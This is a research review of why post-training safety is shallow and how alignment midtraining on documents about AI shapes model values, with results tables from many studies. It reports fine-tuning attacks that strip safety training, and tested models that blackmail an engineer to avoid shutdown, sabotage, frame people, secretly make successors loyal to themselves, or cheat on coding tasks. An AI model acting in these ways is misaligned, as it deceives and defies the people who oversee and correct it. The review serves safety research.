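Several researchers argue that safety training after pretraining is shallow, which would explain why harmless fine-tuning can undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B on the same harmful responses. At each position they calculated

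D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum covers every possible next token. D is 0 when the two models give the same probability to every token. D was high for the first few tokens of the response and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

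The first words of a response strongly affect whether it is harmful, even in a model without safety training. Forcing the base Llama 2 model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The model had learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun, since this is a normal pattern in language.

Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model more than this. People rarely write example responses that begin to help with a harmful request and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Fine-tuning can also remove the protection quickly. The success rate of attacks on the safety-trained Llama 2 rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the largest changes were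 again in the first tokens.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by the amount of data. They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity, since better prediction allows shorter codes for the text. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, their theory predicts

change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

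If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data should worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, taken between 2 and 3 trillion tokens.

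The theory treats the datasets together and does not represent their order, so it supports using more safety data, whether early or late. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more sensitive to fine-tuning in general, which could also explain the TinyLlama result. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

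### Making post-training deeper

Shallow safety may result from the usual training examples, in which case better post-training could correct it. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the response and often made the model more resistant to attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from running DPO in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged DPO suppressed unsafe text by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

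Safety-trained models can also continue a harmful response even when their internal state still distinguishes it from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved as the response went on.

However, deeper post-training has not always been enough. Li, Tang and colleagues included recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues in their SFT data, but their model without verdicts still had an attack success rate of 64.2 per cent when a response began harmfully. The verdicts worked much better, even when the model learned them only in post-training. This suggests that the behaviour developers teach can matter more than the stage at which they teach it.

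### When toxic text makes correction easier

Korbak and colleagues labelled offensive text, and Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text without labels. They reasoned that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

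Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v has length 1, so the measure is 0 for a concept whose direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 for a concept that shares its direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with something useful, suppressing one damages the other. In a tiny test network, a rare feature became less entangled as the training data included more of it.

The team then trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering shifts the model's internal state away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

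| Later correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The base model trained on 4chan text was more toxic but easier to correct. The advantage was large for DPO and steering and very small for SFT. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10 per cent of the training data, and DPO did slightly better at 15 per cent than at 10 or 20. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the models with toxic text also trained on somewhat more text in total.

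Stronger steering reduced toxicity to 2.63 but raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, a serious decline in general ability. Offensive language is also a different problem from helping with a dangerous request. Without steering, optimised attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time on the clean model and 82 per cent on the model trained with toxic text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent.

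The benefit therefore depends on what happens after pretraining. A base model released without correction would be more toxic, and anyone with open weights can run the model without the steering.

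## Training on documents about aligned AI

Web text includes many descriptions of AI, from plots of films in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A language model asked to act as an AI assistant may behave like the AI systems in this text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If this idea is right, developers could reduce misalignment by training models on documents in which AI systems behave well for good reasons. Researchers call this alignment midtraining when it takes place between pretraining and post-training.

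### Changing only the text about AI

Geodesic Research, a group based in Cambridge, tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* in January 2026. It pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. One model trained on this text unchanged. For the second, a program removed most documents about AI and filled the gap with repeated text. The other two trained on the full text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, about misaligned AI for one model and aligned AI for the other.

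The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the new model follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to comply. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,671 of the questions from sources such as articles and podcasts, and the rest from a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the aligned choice and about as many in which it made the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers and film plots. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

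The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents. They also worked much better than filtering. The filtered model had trained on almost nothing about AI in difficult situations, while many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

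The evidence that bad examples cause misalignment is weaker. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model's rate was already close to that, and it was 51 per cent after misaligned documents were added. Those documents made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtering results support the idea better, since filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on one group of questions and 18 on the other.

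### What remained after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, following Olmo 3's recipe with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on aligned documents. The model trained on misaligned documents ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one, much as DPO worked better on models pretrained with 4chan text.

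The 25-point gap does not show that documents work better than post-training aimed at the same problem, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test concerned risks such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers attribute the slight decline of the model trained on aligned documents during post-training to this mismatch. A fairer comparison would have been with an ordinary base model whose SFT data taught good conduct in the same kinds of situation.

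Geodesic also tested whether the documents need to be included from the start of training. One model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread through pretraining and midtraining. Another trained on only 0.5 billion, in a final stage after midtraining that also replayed 0.5 billion tokens of earlier text. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time and the second 15.2 per cent. (The first figure is higher than the 9 per cent above, probably because this comparison used a different prompt.) Adding the documents late therefore had almost the same effect with an eleventh of the data. It would also let a developer revise them without repeating pretraining, which takes about 20,000 processor-hours even for a model of this size.

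Adding the documents late also damaged other abilities less than including them throughout. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to 47 per cent when the documents were added late, and to 45 per cent when they were included throughout. Some individual scores fell further. Including the documents throughout lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a school science test, from 85 to 74, and adding them late lowered the MMLU score from 53 to 47. Geodesic trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

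The test raises a larger doubt, because the documents were written from 64 per cent of its questions, and even the textbook questions had the same format and author as those. The models also only had to choose the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task with tools. Models of this size could not attempt such a task. In another experiment, the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

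### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of Geodesic's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One copy of the pretrained model trained on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another trained on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

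On Geodesic's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. This order mostly disappeared on the other tests. OpenAI's chat tests included one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception. On most of the chat tests, the two kinds of document gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. On one, the misaligned documents led to better behavior. Average scores did not differ significantly on the agent tests, some of which used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

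OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which could help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. If so, the topic of the documents matters more than how the AI in them behaves. Other explanations are possible, because 340 million tokens may be too few and OpenAI did not try inserting the documents earlier or using other kinds. But the result shows that a gain on two-option questions does not always carry over to realistic tasks.

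### Explaining a value before demonstrating it

Geodesic's documents describe particular decisions. Another approach first trains the model on documents that explain a developer's general principles, then fine-tunes it on examples that follow them. Examples alone can leave the motive for a behaviour unclear. An assistant might recommend cream cheese because it is cheap or because it is American, and those two motives would lead to different advice about buying a car.

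In May 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues illustrated this approach, which they named Model Spec Midtraining, with an experiment about cream cheese. (A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave.) One set of documents linked cream cheese to affordability and another linked it to America. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, fine-tuned them all on the same examples in favour of cream cheese, and tested whether they had come to favour affordable things or American ones.

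They also applied the method to agentic misalignment, a test from Anthropic in which a model working with tools can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), who repeated these experiments in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, give the original rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Training | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 54% | 68% |
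| Examples of good conduct with reasoning | 14% | 48% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same examples | 7% | 5% |

The documents made a small difference to one model and a very large one to the other. Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they tested the released versions. However, both starting models seem to have already been post-trained, since one is an "Instruct" version and the other has no public base model. The results therefore support explaining values before demonstrating them, but they do not show that the explanation has to come before all post-training.

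### Reasons and actions at Anthropic

Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in these fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. It argues that in an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

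They first tried to close the gap with SFT. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | 3% |
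| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every response in the second row avoids the misaligned action, yet training on them had only a small effect. Responses that also explained the choice worked much better. The success of the advice data is more surprising because it looks very different from the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model uses no tools. This success depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step the rate was 19 per cent, so conversations about dilemmas helped little on their own.

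Training on situations like those in the test also failed to reduce misalignment on a broader automated assessment, where training on the advice data did better. Training on data close to a safety test can therefore make the test uninformative without making the model much safer.

Kutasov and colleagues then put the explanations into documents and trained base models on them before SFT. Some documents discussed the constitution. Others were stories about AI characters who behaved well, with narration that explained their reasons. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted the situations in the tests. After training on a large set of both kinds of document, the blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model that skipped the document stage. The experiment did not control for the effect of the extra training.

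Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on instruction data. For each document, they had Claude write a question that the document would answer, and they trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents learned the facts of the constitution better and invented fewer answers, though the difference on open-ended questions was small. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns most facts from pretraining text and learns how to use them from conversations. Conversations about unfamiliar facts might teach an assistant to make things up.

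The effect also lasted through reinforcement learning. The team took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them already trained on constitution documents, and trained them all on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The baseline improved too, but the models trained on documents kept their advantage. The beliefs these models attributed to Claude still differed from those they gave as their own, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

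Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the blackmail tests. Anthropic changed its training data and reinforcement learning at the same time, so this result cannot be credited to the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

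### A shipping task with two motives

A model's behaviour on a safety test rarely reveals its motive. Baines and colleagues designed a task that makes the motive easier to see. The model works as a dispatcher and assigns a trading voyage to one of several crews. It can follow a charter, under which cost is irrelevant, or choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit.

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The example below comes from the training data, with the separate charges added up. The voyage has a difficulty of 4, and all five crews have the required specialty.

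| Crew | Skill | Voyages this week | Total cost | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 405 | Yes |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 510 | No |
| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 795 | No |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 815 | No |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 890 | No |

Kest is both the only qualified crew and the cheapest, so we can't infer the motive from the choice. If Kest charged 200 more, Uvara would be the cheapest, and the two motives would lead to different choices.

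The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues midtrained separate copies on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit, or on unrelated text. They added general instruction tuning, then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments. In one version, all the assignments were ambiguous, like the example above. In others, 164 (2 per cent) clearly favoured one motive. The test used only cases where the motives conflict. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew.

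| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model learned. But 164 examples in favour of profit reduced charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent, and the charter documents' advantage over unrelated text shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. Using a billion tokens of documents raised charter-following only to 17 per cent.

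Baines and colleagues describe a reversal in both directions, but the effect was weaker when the documents favoured profit and the examples favoured the charter. After 164 of these examples, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's, while the control model followed the charter 77 per cent of the time. The profit documents therefore kept much of their influence in this case.

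The figure of 2 per cent also makes the result look more surprising than it is. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence about which motive is right, and all the other examples favour profit. It is therefore reasonable for a model that learns from its examples to follow those over documents about other dispatchers. The problem is still serious, because real post-training data can also contain a few examples or rewards that favour the wrong motive, and developers may not notice them.

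Talking to the model would not reveal the change. After the 164 examples, the model trained on charter documents still knew the rules, recited them and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. But it had become more sensitive to the cost of following the charter, and abandoned it more often as that cost rose.

### Rules that the examples leave out

A developer cannot demonstrate the right behavior for every situation a model will meet, so the main hope for alignment midtraining is that documents will teach the model how to behave in the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew, one of which was the weekly limit on voyages.

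All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including the control models trained without charter documents. On the two missing rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19 to 53 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. The documents helped, but not enough to make the models follow these two rules reliably.

Much of the effect seems to come from worked examples inside the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ambiguous assignments, documents with worked examples raised the rate of following the charter from 22 to 65 per cent, while the same amount of text that only described the charter raised it to 37 per cent. Documents are therefore less distinct from demonstrations than they first appear.

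A second task used Python 4, an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules, and training on them weakened what GLM-4.5-Air had learned about the other four. The model followed those four in 75 per cent of test problems before this fine-tuning, but in only 50 per cent after 1,024 examples. It found ordinary ways to write the same programs.

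It is also hard to predict from a written spec which values a model will pick up beyond those demonstrated in training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how the models' support for other values changed. The change had a correlation of only 0.05 with the similarity between two values' written descriptions, but 0.45 with the similarity between the model's internal states when it applied the values.

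### Later training can undo the effect

Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning, using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. They report that charter documents gave a 34-point advantage over the control after SFT (20 points in their full results table), but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned before answering still knew the charter, but it no longer determined their final choice. They sometimes quoted it word for word and used it to narrow the options, then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

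Even harmless fine-tuning can remove the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for training on questions and answers. The documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about format. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The experiment introduced the documents after the model's original post-training and did not replay them, though replay is an obvious thing to try.

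Developers can also prepare a model for later training on bad data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. They midtrained the base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly for the sake of safety research when this token is present, and normally when it is absent. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in every prompt, and tested it without the token.

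The model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a model given the same prompts but no documents. On tests of broader misalignment, its average rate was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other model. As intended, it also kept harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. This is a better result against emergent misalignment than Geodesic got with its earlier documents.

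However, inoculation prompting, a much simpler method that needs no midtraining, reduced risky advice more. Its fine-tuning prompts openly ask for harmful advice, so the model is less likely to learn bad behaviour as its normal conduct. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the benefit of their documents did not hold reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning could bring the bad behaviour back even without the token.

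### Where the findings conflict

The clearest disagreement is about how well Model Spec Midtraining withstands bad examples in the fine-tuning data. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples in the original data with responses that violated the spec. The table gives the rate of misaligned behaviour for Qwen2.5 32B.

| Examples that violate the spec | Documents, then examples | Examples alone |
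|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | – |

Documents helped at every tested level of bad examples, as in the original study. But when 20 per cent of the examples were bad, the model was as misaligned as one that had received neither documents nor examples of good conduct. Qwen3 32B reached that point only at 80 per cent.

The original study reported a much flatter curve and concluded that the method was robust. Its curve starts at about 50 per cent misaligned behaviour with no bad examples, but the study elsewhere reports 5 per cent for the same condition. The lower figure is probably right, because the released model scored 3 per cent when Baines and colleagues tested it. A curve that starts at 50 per cent, close to the rate without this training, can show little further harm.

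They also question whether the documents change what a model learns from examples, which is the central claim of the cream cheese experiment. Documents about America might make a model more favourable to America without any examples. To separate the two effects, they calculate

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model favours, say, American things. The result is positive only if documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two motives, it was clearly positive in six cases and marginally so in one, and five showed no significant effect. For Llama it was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, and for Mistral Nemo 0.01 and 0.20. The combined effect exists in some models, but a developer could not count on it in a new one.

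The disagreement about reinforcement learning may be small, because the studies rewarded different behaviour. Anthropic's effect lasted through training that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems, and in the shipping task the reward was equally consistent with both motives. The documents' effect may last when later training supports it and fade when later training is neutral, but no study has compared these kinds of reward on the same model.

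The results on undemonstrated behaviour also differ, perhaps because the tasks are different. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that blackmail is wrong, so Anthropic's documents only had to link that view to AI assistants. The shipping task's limit on weekly voyages was invented, so the model could not have learned it from web pages. That makes it a harder test of learning new rules, but perhaps a less relevant one for a developer who mainly wants a model to apply familiar ethics in a new setting.

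Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may do this better, which is the main objection to their study. Their general instruction tuning used about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's full post-training and included neither RLHF nor training to reason. More post-training on data that agrees with the documents might make the motive more stable, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. But more post-training would also create more opportunities for the model to learn something else from conflicting examples and badly designed rewards.
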